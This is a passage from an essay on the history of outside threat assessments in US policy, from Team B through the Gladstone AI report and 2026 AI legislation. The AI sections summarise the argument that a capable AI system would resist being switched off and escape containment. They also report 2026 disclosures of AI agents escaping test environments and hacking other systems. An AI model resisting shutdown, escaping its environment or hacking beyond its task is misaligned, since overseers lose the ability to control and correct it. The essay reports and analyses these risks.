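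The panel's members had more influence on the public debate. In November 1976 Pipes and Nitze helped launch the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for higher military spending and against the arms control treaty then under negotiation. When the CIA refused to declassify the report, Pipes suggested that he and his colleagues write articles on the same subject without using secret information. In July 1977 he published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary*, making the panel's argument in public while most of the evidence against it remained secret.

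Ronald Reagan joined the committee in 1979 and gave jobs to more than thirty of its members after he became president. Pipes handled Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff, and Nitze negotiated with the Soviet Union over missiles in Europe. Wolfowitz, who had advised the panel, ran policy planning at the State Department. Pipes asked what the CIA had done with his panel's report, but the administration did not pursue the matter.

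Anne Cahn, a political scientist who had worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gives the panel much of the blame for the American military build-up of the 1980s. "Team B: The trillion dollar experiment", a 1993 article she wrote with the historian John Prados for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, examines whether the outsiders contributed to it. Cahn argued that exaggerated claims of Soviet strength had led the United States to spend a trillion dollars on arms against a country that was collapsing. She developed this argument in her 1998 book *Killing Detente*.

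Part of her argument is sound. The panel's members helped spread the fear of Soviet superiority, and several of them then held posts where they could act on it. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* also attributes the American build-up largely to this fear. But the fear did not depend on the panel. The Soviet Union was visibly deploying large new missiles, and the agencies soon predicted in their own estimates that the Minuteman force would be vulnerable. Military spending had begun to rise under Carter, who increased it further after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Many supporters of the build-up also deny that the money was wasted, because they think it helped end the Cold War.

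The panel probably made it easier to win support for the U.S. military build-up, but nobody has shown that the build-up would have been much smaller without it. In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, rather than the 4 to 5 percent in earlier estimates, but this had little effect. According to Garthoff, administration officials had used the higher figures to argue for larger budgets, and they stopped mentioning those figures after the revision.

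## Three warnings after the Cold War, 1998 to 2004

After the Cold War, the main question about missiles shifted from how many Moscow had to when a much poorer country might build one that could reach the United States. In a 1995 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that for the next 15 years no country besides the five established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to hit Canada or the 48 contiguous states. Republicans who wanted a national missile defense were furious. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, critics complained that the analysts had played down foreign help and the chance that a country might buy a long-range missile.

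Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence, reviewed the estimate and found faults in its method but no political bias. Congress had also ordered an outside review and chose Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary under Ford, to lead it.

### The Rumsfeld Commission changes the question

Like Team B, the commission saw the agencies' secret data and came to a more alarming conclusion than the agencies had, but its members had more varied opinions. Leaders of both parties in Congress nominated the commissioners. The nine included Paul Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B, but also Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long criticized missile defense, and Lee Butler, a retired general who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. A unanimous warning from this group was better evidence than one from a panel of known pessimists. Rumsfeld had made unanimity easier to reach, though, by recording an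 objection only if at least two members supported it.

The *Executive Summary* of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States came out on July 15, 1998. The commission examined what other countries could do once they decided to, whereas the intelligence agencies had tried to forecast what those countries would probably do. It concluded that North Korea and Iran could each inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision" to acquire that ability, and that Iraq would need ten years.

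The commissioners gave three reasons for thinking a country could now build an intercontinental missile (ICBM) this quickly. A country that only wanted to threaten a city could accept a few inaccurate and unreliable missiles, so it did not need the long test programs the United States and the Soviet Union had run. It could get designs, parts and engineers from abroad. It could also hide much of the work, and the commissioners believed North Korea had deployed its medium-range No Dong missile long before the US government knew.

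Concealment mattered because it could shorten the warning time. If a program takes five years and American analysts discover it after three, the government has two years' warning. A defense that takes five years to build would then be ready three years too late.

The commission's five-year figure was a capability estimate, and it came with no probability that any country would make the decision.

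### North Korea's launch and the record since

On August 31, less than seven weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. American analysts had expected two stages. The third stage failed, and the satellite North Korea said it was launching did not reach orbit. The launch supported the commission's claim that the United States could be surprised. It was weaker evidence for the five-year figure, because the rocket was much smaller than the Taepo Dong 2, the missile the commission was most worried about.

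The agencies then changed their approach, and in their 1999 estimate they described both what countries "could" do and what they would "most likely" do. Greg Thielmann complains in his Arms Control Association article that they put the worst case first. They opened with the judgment that Iran could test an ICBM with Russian help in the second half of the next decade.

The agencies had also changed what they counted as a threat. In 1995 they asked when a country would have a missile that could reach the 48 contiguous states. In 1999 they asked when it could first test one that could reach any of the 50 states, including Alaska, parts of which are thousands of kilometers closer to North Korea than California is. These changes explain some of the apparent growth in the threat between the two estimates.

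| Assessment | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 estimate | No new country able to hit the 48 states or Canada by 2010 | Correct |
| 1998 commission | North Korean ICBM possible within about five years of a decision | First ICBM test in July 2017 |
| 1998 commission | Iranian ICBM possible within five years of a decision | No known ICBM |
| 1998 commission | Iraqi ICBM possible within ten years, once UN controls ended | None before the US invasion of 2003 |
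| 1999 estimate | Iran could test an ICBM between about 2005 and 2010 | No test |

North Korea first tested the Taepo Dong 2 in July 2006, and it failed within a minute of launch. The country's first successful ICBM test came 19 years after the commission's report. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could have a usable ICBM by 2035 if it decided to build one.

The commission's defenders can answer that its five-year timeline started only when a government decided to build an ICBM, and outsiders don't know when, or whether, either government did. North Korea also suspended its long-range tests from 1999 to 2006 after talks with the United States, so diplomacy may have delayed the danger. But the commissioners had written that both countries were already working on missiles to threaten American territory, so a reader in 1998 would have expected an ICBM well before 2010.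 The commission was right that North Korea would become a threat, but the estimate it criticized was closer on timing.

Congress had not asked the commissioners for a remedy, so they had no official view on one. Garwin wrote in 2000 that the commission had never said whether the country should build a missile defense, but supporters of missile defense used the report anyway. In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a defense as soon as the technology allowed, and in 2002, with Rumsfeld again defense secretary, the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited such defenses. The report probably helped the supporters, but North Korea's launch came so soon afterward that the effects of the two are hard to separate.

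### Hart-Rudman and the attack at home

A second commission gave a more accurate warning but was much less successful. In 1998 President Bill Clinton and Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed on a broad study of national security. Defense Secretary William Cohen chartered the commission, and his department paid $10 million for it. Two former senators, the Democrat Gary Hart and the Republican Warren Rudman, led the fourteen-member commission, which Gingrich later joined.

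The U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century published the first of its three reports, *New World Coming*, in September 1999. The report covered the next 25 years and concluded that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". The second report, in April 2000, proposed a national strategy. In the third, released on January 31, 2001, the commissioners wrote that the country had no coherent government structure for dealing with an attack on American soil. They proposed a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handled disasters.

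The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* describes how little attention the reports received. When Hart and the commission's executive director presented the first to the editors of three leading newspapers, they got "some serious yawns". The Clinton White House largely ignored the first two reports. In spring 2001, Hart and Rudman explained the third to Rumsfeld, Secretary of State Colin Powell and National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice, but none committed to any of its proposals.

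In May, President George W. Bush instead asked Vice President Dick Cheney to study the terrorist threat and recommend improvements. Cheney's task force did not start serious work until just before September 11. The administration may have had reason to do its own study before such a large reorganization, but it showed no urgency.

Congress did slightly more. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Phase One Report of the United States Commission on National Security* (1999) records a hearing on the first report that October. In spring 2001, committees held about six brief hearings that touched on the third. Representative Mac Thornberry of Texas introduced a bill in March 2001 to create the proposed agency, but it did not pass. Only two subcommittee members, Jon Kyl and Dianne Feinstein, attended a Senate hearing in April. They broadly accepted the warning but doubted that Congress would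 support a major reorganization. Rudman told them that some experts thought the public would never understand the danger "until it happens".

The hearing was the third that Kyl and Feinstein had held in about a year, each on a different commission's findings. At least six official and private studies of threats to the country appeared in the few years before the attacks. The repetition should have made the warning more credible, but it may also have made each new report seem less newsworthy. The government's own specialists had other priorities. According to Annenberg, senior FBI officials told congressional staff on September 10 that radical animal rights and environmental groups were the greatest terrorist threat in the country.

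### Could the warning have prevented anything?

The commission was right about the danger, and the attack came within two years of its first report. But the commission had named no group, target or method, and its forecast covered 25 years. If "likely" meant a 70 percent chance spread evenly over that period, the chance of an attack was about 4.7 percent in any one year and about 3 percent between the third report and September 11. An official who fully accepted the forecast would have had good reason to reorganize the government, but no particular reason to expect an attack that summer.

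The proposed agency was also poorly suited to stopping this plot. The September 11 hijackers entered the country with visas, trained at American flight schools and boarded ordinary flights. The agency would have included neither the State Department officials who issued visas nor the aviation regulators who set airport security rules. It would also have left out the FBI and the CIA, whose failure to share information about two of the hijackers was one of the most important missed chances.

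Rudman himself said that adopting all the recommendations at once "probably wouldn't have made a difference". Annenberg argues, more modestly, that planning for an attack could have been months further along, sparing the country some of the confusion that followed. This is more plausible, though the Department of Homeland Security took about two months to open even after Congress created it.

Bush at first resisted creating a department and instead set up a White House office in October 2001. He changed his mind in June 2002, and Congress passed the law creating one that November. The new department included all four agencies that Hart and Rudman had wanted to combine, but with 22 agencies and over 170,000 employees, it was much larger than they had proposed. It also split up and recombined the customs and immigration services, whereas the commission had wanted the agencies it merged to stay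 distinct.

Congress mostly ignored the commission's advice to have a single homeland security committee in each house. Both houses chose a lead committee, but other committees kept their powers. In 2011 and 2012, more than 100 committees and subcommittees claimed authority over the department.

The commission influenced the new department, since members of Congress had used its proposal to draft bills before Bush changed his mind. But Congress passed such a bill only after the September 11 attacks. It is less clear that the remedy was sound. After FEMA responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many critics blamed the agency's loss of independence inside a department focused on terrorism.

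### A climate scenario becomes a secret forecast

In 2003 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition, paid for a report on how sudden climate change could affect national security. WBUR's *Abrupt Climate Change* (2004) reports that the Pentagon hired Peter Schwartz, the head of the scenario-planning firm Global Business Network. He wrote the report with his colleague Doug Randall.

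Their scenario concerned an ocean current that carries warm, salty water north through the Atlantic. The water releases heat that keeps Europe mild, then becomes dense enough to sink and return south at depth. Melting ice and heavier rain make the northern water less salty and therefore less dense. If the water stops sinking, the current slows and may collapse.

Schwartz and Randall (2003), in *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications*, based their scenario on a roughly century-long cold period about 8,200 years ago, which scientists linked to such a collapse. They assumed that the world would keep warming until 2010 and the current would then begin to collapse. In their scenario, average temperatures fall by 2020 by up to 6°F (about 3°C) in northern Europe and up to 5°F in Asia and North America, while parts of Australia, South America and southern Africa warm by up to 4°F.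 Drought lasts for most of the decade in important farming regions.

They then imagined how countries might react as food, water and energy ran short:

- 2007: a storm breaks through Dutch sea defenses and makes The Hague unlivable
- 2012: drought and cold push Scandinavians south
- 2015: members of the European Union skirmish over food and water
- 2018: Russia joins the European Union
- 2025: the European Union nears collapse, and China falls into civil war

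Schwartz and Randall wrote on the first page that the scenario was "not the most likely". The climate scientists they interviewed had called it extreme, because the changes would probably affect fewer regions and could be much smaller. Schwartz and Randall called the risk "uncertain and quite possibly small", but thought the Pentagon should study it because the consequences would be serious.

The report became public in early February 2004, according to beSpacific, and *Fortune* magazine covered it as "The Pentagon's Weather Nightmare". Two weeks later *The Observer*, a British newspaper, described it as a secret document the Pentagon had suppressed. Other news stories called it classified and said it projected that Britain would soon have a Siberian climate. The Pentagon's archive copy is marked unclassified and approved for unlimited release.

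*An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* (2004), an online bulletin about the report, noted that both Pentagon officials and the authors called the report's projections highly improbable. Andrew Marshall, the office's director, said much of the study was speculation. The authors had said much the same on their first page, so the Pentagon was distancing itself more from the newspapers' version than from the report.

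### How a scenario differs from a forecast

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability, and later events can show whether it was good. Planners use scenarios, which are stories about what might follow if something happened, to find out whether they would be ready. Schwartz and Randall wrote that they wanted to "further the strategic conversation" rather than predict the weather.

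Detail makes a scenario more useful for planning but less likely to come true. Suppose the current had a 2 percent chance of collapsing in the 2010s. If a collapse had a 30 percent chance of cooling Europe that much, and such cooling had a 10 percent chance of causing skirmishes within the European Union, the whole sequence had a probability of

0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0006

or 0.06 percent. But a reader may find the full story *more* believable than the bare claim that a current might collapse, because each event seems to explain the next.

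The way the report was written made it easier to mistake for a forecast. Scenario planners usually write several contrasting stories so that nobody treats one as the expected future, but Schwartz and Randall developed only one in detail, and they told it in the present tense with dates. They also wrote that a more dire scenario than gradual warming "may actually be unfolding". Newspapers would probably have exaggerated the report anyway, but a second scenario in which the current merely weakened would have made the report's purpose clearer.

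The scenario was almost completely wrong as a forecast. The current did not collapse in 2010, Europe has warmed faster than any other continent, and The Hague did not become uninhabitable. Russia did not join the European Union, and in 2022 it invaded Ukraine.

Despite these failures, the risk was real enough to justify the Pentagon's decision to study it. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the current would very likely weaken this century, and had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Some later studies estimate a higher chance of collapse this century, though other researchers dispute their methods. The scenario's date, however, was far too early to use as a planning assumption, and the scenario had no clear effect on policy.

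### The Office of Net Assessment since 2025

The office opened in 1973 and began comparing American and Soviet strengths, weaknesses and trends for the defense secretary. Marshall, who had come from RAND, ran it until January 2015. It had a small staff, paid outside researchers for many of its studies, and cost about $10 million to $20 million a year out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025).

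On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that he reassigned the staff and ended the office's contracts, but also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it in line with his priorities. A month earlier, Senator Chuck Grassley had questioned whether the office was still producing net assessments and accused it of wasting money. The Pentagon said it closed the office to focus resources on the most pressing national security challenges. Neither Grassley's criticism nor the Pentagon's statement mentioned the climate scenario, which was by then more than twenty years old.

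CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, published an appeal to reconsider the closure, arguing that the office had often produced important insights by challenging conventional wisdom. Some later accounts say the Pentagon restored the office with a smaller budget. But the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), current to August 2026, still lists the office and its director's post as disestablished, and lists no director after James Baker, who held the post when the office closed.

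## American studies of AI risk, 2017 to 2026

JASON gave the Pentagon's research office a reassuring report on artificial intelligence in January 2017, two years before the office dropped the group. The office had asked how close researchers were to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. It hoped to build such machines. Existing robots worked well only in narrow, orderly settings, and the office wanted ones that could cope with unpredictable places and hostile opponents.

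### JASON looks for general intelligence

The office asked the group whether researchers had made the breakthroughs a machine would need to gather and organize knowledge of any kind, and whether they had created the elements of general reasoning and planning. It also asked whether they understood human social thinking well enough to build systems that people would trust. Well-known scientists had raised possible pitfalls of AI in a 2015 open letter, and the office wanted to know whether anyone could verify that AI agents would do what people wanted.

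In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON answered the first question with "Generally speaking, no". Its scientists thought that AI was still advancing one subject at a time and that self-driving cars did not rely on general intelligence. They called methods for verifying AI agents immature.

JASON was dismissive of the "existential threats" that people like Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had described, writing that to most computer scientists they seemed "at best uninformed". It argued that these warnings were about AGI, a small research field making little progress. The recent successes came from deep learning, in which a large neural network learns from huge amounts of data, and JASON expected deep learning to affect AGI "only modestly". It advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest.

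JASON had considered opposing views. Its members heard seventeen speakers over three days, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the open letter. They also relied on a panel of prominent AI researchers that had recently found no cause to think AI was an imminent threat.

Most of this accurately described AI in January 2017. JASON was also right that deep learning was hard to verify and easy to attack, and that only organizations with very large data sets and many chips could do the most advanced research. It was wrong about where general abilities would come from. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a single deep learning model that was trained on text and could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task. JASON had treated AI and AGI as separate fields, so it did not count rapid progress in AI as evidence about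 AGI, even though it had noticed that each success in AI shifted the boundary between them.

Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, went well beyond JASON's finding that AGI showed no sign of arriving soon. The Pentagon released JASON's report and did not disown it.

### A nonproliferation bureau asks about AI

GPT-3 alarmed Jeremie and Edouard Harris, two brothers who had founded an AI company in 2016. In *Avoiding extinction*, a GZERO Media interview, Jeremie Harris says they expected the approach behind GPT-3 to make AI's capabilities grow radically faster. They founded Gladstone AI with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, and started briefing the government in 2021. According to TIME, many officials agreed that the risks were serious but said that another team or department was responsible for dealing with them.

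Late that year the brothers found a willing office, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. It delivered a 247-page report on February 26, 2024, and published it two weeks later.

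The sponsor probably affected the framing. A bureau that tracks weapons of mass destruction would want to know whether AI resembled one, and Harris and colleagues described the risks as "WMD-like" from their first sentence.

### The evidence for two dangers

The first danger, weaponization, is that people could use AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. They might use a model stolen from an American laboratory.

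The second danger is loss of control, in which an AI system becomes capable enough to escape every effort to contain it. Developers train AI systems to achieve goals. The argument is that a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, whatever its goal, because it couldn't achieve that goal once it was off. Harris and colleagues added that nobody knew how to make sure such a system would behave as its developers intended. They also thought competition made both dangers worse, because a company that expects the first AGI to earn most of the profits has a strong reason to put speed ahead of safety.

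Much of their evidence came from conversations with more than 200 people, some of whom worked at the leading AI companies and spoke anonymously. Egan's CNN story, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, quotes one who thought that releasing a particular future model for anyone to download would be "horribly bad", because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy". The model is unnamed in the quotation, so nobody can check the prediction.

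Harris and colleagues also asked technical staff for the chance that AI would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Harris and colleagues warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. The estimates also came from only five to ten people, according to a later post by Harris that Krietzberg cites in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*.

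Nothing of the kind happened in 2024, but one quiet year is weak evidence against even the highest estimate. A reader who initially thought 20 percent and 1 percent were equally likely to be the right figure should lower their confidence in the 20 percent figure only from 50 to about 45 percent. This is because a quiet year had an 80 percent chance if the higher figure was right, not much less than the 99 percent chance if the lower one was.

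In discussing loss of control, Harris and colleagues acknowledged that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave either dangerously or safely. They relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, and said this approach had "significant limitations". They also warned that companies predicting AGI within a few years might have reasons to exaggerate.

### Limits on training, models and chips

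The report proposed defense in depth, meaning several overlapping controls, so that no single failure would be disastrous. The executive branch would begin with temporary safeguards and an office to monitor AI. Over the following years, Congress would create a permanent regulator, and the United States would seek treaties and an international AI agency.

They based the rules on "breakout time", a term from nuclear policy. For AI, they defined it as the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matched the best existing one. In simplified form,

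*T* = *C* / *R*

where *C* is the computation needed to train the model and *R* is the amount the developer can do each month. If training takes 360,000 chip-months, a developer with 20,000 chips needs 18 months. But if better algorithms halve the computation needed, the same chips can do the job in nine. To keep the breakout time at 18 months, a regulator would then have to cut the developer's supply to 10,000 chips.

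Eighteen months was the authors' own example for a model equal to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, on worst-case assumptions. Their main proposals for the industry were these:

- a legal ceiling on the computation used to train a model, which the regulator could set, for example, just above the level of GPT-4
- a lower threshold above which companies would need permission to train and release models
- urgent consideration of a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, with possible jail terms
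- tighter controls on making and exporting AI chips, perhaps with built-in monitoring to detect large training runs
- civil and criminal liability for harm, and emergency powers to deal with fast-moving incidents

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The regulator could raise the ceiling once developers had shown that the best models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous.

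The plan's main technical weakness, which it acknowledged, was that algorithms could improve. It suggested that the regulator could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might hurt American companies and prove unworkable. A ceiling would also give companies a new reason to look for more efficient training methods.

### Objections and replies

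In *On the Gladstone Report*, one of the most detailed reviews, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with most of the report's picture but thought its case would not convince an informed skeptic and its computing thresholds were too strict. Someone replying on the authors' behalf explained that every number was only an illustration and that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway. Readers had made a similar mistake with the Pentagon's climate scenario twenty years earlier.

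The anonymous interviews are hard to assess because readers can't find out who spoke to Gladstone or how typical those people were. With a review such as the International AI Safety Report, they can look up the underlying studies. Employees who feared for their jobs might not have spoken without anonymity. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to talk to a firm known for warning about it. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that his team had sought out skeptics and held workshops where government weapons experts tried to find faults in its analysis. These steps would reduce the bias, though this is the firm's own account.

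Gladstone also had a stake in the outcome. It ran AI briefings for government employees, and parts of its plan called for heavy spending on educating officials about AI. Beall left to start Americans for AI Safety, a political committee that launched the day the report came out. It hoped to raise millions of dollars and get an AI safety law passed by the end of 2024, which did not happen. The Harrises answered doubts about their motives by pointing to their years in the technology industry. They argued that a catastrophe could shut down AI research for everyone.

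Critics also complained that AGI did not exist. Krietzberg called the report's dependence on it a "glaring hole", since many experts doubted that anyone would ever build it. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told him that AGI was still a long way off and that problems such as bias and deepfakes also needed attention. Bader still liked much of the plan, including better protection for the AI supply chain. It is fair to say that the evidence was indirect, but a government that wants to prepare for a technology has to study it before it exists. JASON had made much the same objection three years before GPT-3.

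The stronger objection was about feasibility. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. Its policy was to demand more information from developers above a threshold, and he did not expect that to change without "some kind of exogenous shock". He also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would drive open-source developers to Europe. Edouard Harris replied that the team had spent a long time looking for alternatives to such a ban. It recommended the ban because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply strip its safeguards, and a company cannot take the weights back once it has published them.

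Harris and colleagues accepted that some of their recommendations might be flawed and asked for experts to vet them. They also acknowledged that regulation could do harm if AI developed more slowly than they expected.

### Neither endorsed nor rejected

The State Department did not reject the report, and neither the department official nor the White House spokesperson who commented on it disputed any of its findings. According to Egan, the official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report and repeated the substance of the printed disclaimer. The spokesperson praised President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass a bipartisan law.

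The department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to the dangers it monitors. The study was supposed to inform that decision. The missing answer matters more than the disclaimer because, without it, outsiders can't tell whether the study served its purpose.

Federal officials treated another AI study more harshly. In October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, helped organize a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia, in which outside researchers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes a WIRED investigation, which found that NIST never published the completed report on the exercise. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with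 the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so this explanation rests on unnamed sources, as does much of Gladstone's evidence.

If the account is correct, officials withheld the study because they expected their successors to object to it. They were at least partly wrong, since the new administration called for the same kind of testing in its July 2025 AI plan, though it also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its guidance on AI risk. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under Biden as well.

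NIST did publish some results from the program that included the exercise. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven AI applications for evaluation. It is unclear how much the paper overlaps with the unpublished report.

### The warnings and the incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 gave the most support to Gladstone's warning about cyberattacks. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) credits with "unprecedented cyber capabilities". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the National Security Agency was urging immediate upgrades to encryption standards because of new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. These developments confirmed that AI could give an attacker dangerous abilities,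 but nobody had used it for an attack on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

There was also some evidence about loss of control. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. In 2024 Gladstone had to rely mostly on theory to argue that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes. These incidents are direct evidence that they sometimes do, but much weaker evidence that a future system could defeat all human efforts to contain it, since the companies discovered what had happened and kept operating their models.

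The report's example of a training ceiling looks worse. Companies soon trained models with far more computation than GPT-4, and other developers published the weights of models that matched it. No catastrophe followed in the next two years. A ceiling just above GPT-4 would therefore have blocked many useful models, at least for a time. Supporters could answer that the regulator would have raised the ceiling as evidence of safety came in, and that nobody could have known the outcome in advance. The main forecast about timing is still open. According to the report, several leading companies had said AGI could arrive by 2028.

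### Similar proposals in Congress

By December 2026 Congress was considering ideas similar to Gladstone's, but most of them predated the report. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month the bureau invited bids. OpenAI had advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a framework with an independent body to issue licenses. A month later Biden's executive order required developers to report their largest training runs.

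President Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025. His administration worried that regulation would slow AI development and opposed the states' attempts to regulate the most advanced models. By then, federal policy was moving away from Gladstone's advice.

In autumn 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to create an AI testing program in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models before release. In September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

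Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for AI safety so far but thought this clause made it harmful on balance. In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the bill included a power to suspend a model's development or release and would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

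Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was one of three serious proposals before Congress in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act, and two House Democrats and a Republican had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with Gladstone's plan.

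| Gladstone proposal | Already public before the report | Proposals of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI regulator | The senators' 2023 framework | All three |
| Permission for advanced models | OpenAI and the 2023 framework | MONITOR requires approval before release |
| Limits on training | Biden's order required reports, not limits | SAFE AI allows limits on the growth of capabilities or on what goes into development |
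| Liability for developers | The 2023 framework | SAFE AI covers unintended actions that harm others |

The SAFE AI Act's limits on training are the closest match to a distinctive part of Gladstone's plan. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would, in effect, let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. But Gladstone wanted to cap the size of training runs, while the Act is aimed at how fast AI systems might improve one another. The Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas the other two bills rely on independent organizations to check the models.

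Nobody has traced any of these provisions to the Gladstone report, for example by finding a sponsor who credited it, language copied from it, or a record that the bureau acted on it. The Harrises had briefed officials since 2021 and may have changed some minds, but OpenAI, the senators and the Biden administration were promoting similar ideas at the same time.

The announcement of the Mythos model better explains why the government changed direction. Bullock dates the shift to that announcement, which came after months in which the White House had dismissed concerns about AI and national security. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing MONITOR's requirement for approval before release as in effect formalizing what the administration was already doing. This fits Allen's 2024 prediction that only an outside shock would change the policy.

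Gladstone had also worried that AI would move faster than ordinary lawmaking, and the SAFE AI Act has this problem. It would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

### California asks before it legislates

An expert report had a much clearer effect in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He sought advice on what to do instead from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

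The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders evaluate their models. In July State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, expanded another bill, SB 53, to include several of these ideas, and credited the group's work. Newsom signed it in September. The law protects employees who raise concerns and requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require outside evaluations.

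This influence is traceable because the legislature cited the group in the law. The experts had advantages that Gladstone lacked. The governor had just vetoed one bill and needed to know what he could sign, and Wiener already had another bill he could amend. The group's advice was also much easier for companies to accept than a ceiling on training. Some were already publishing safety plans, which CSIS describes as part of an emerging consensus on how to regulate advanced AI. SB 53 therefore turned some existing practices into legal duties, which probably helps explain how it became law within four months of the report.

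## AI assessments for many governments and for companies, 2023 to 2026

Gladstone and the California experts each wrote for a single government. In November 2023, the governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to share an assessment. Britain commissioned it, and Bengio's team published the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The second edition had so many backers that no single government could suppress it, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, declined to support it.

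### Who controls the shared report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, chaired both editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the second edition that an independent team of more than thirty writers had "full discretion" over the content and that the chair was ultimately responsible. More than thirty countries and international organizations, including China, India and the European Union, nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

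The UK AI Security Institute, a research body in the British science department, ran the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. RAND reviewed a draft, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the writers were assessing.

Governments have less control over Bengio's report than over the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which they approve line by line. That process lets a government weaken a sentence it dislikes, but makes it awkward for that government to disown the result. Bengio's writers did not need anyone's approval, so the governments behind them are less committed to what they wrote. The disclaimer covers all the governments, and even the chair, so readers can't tell from it who disagreed.

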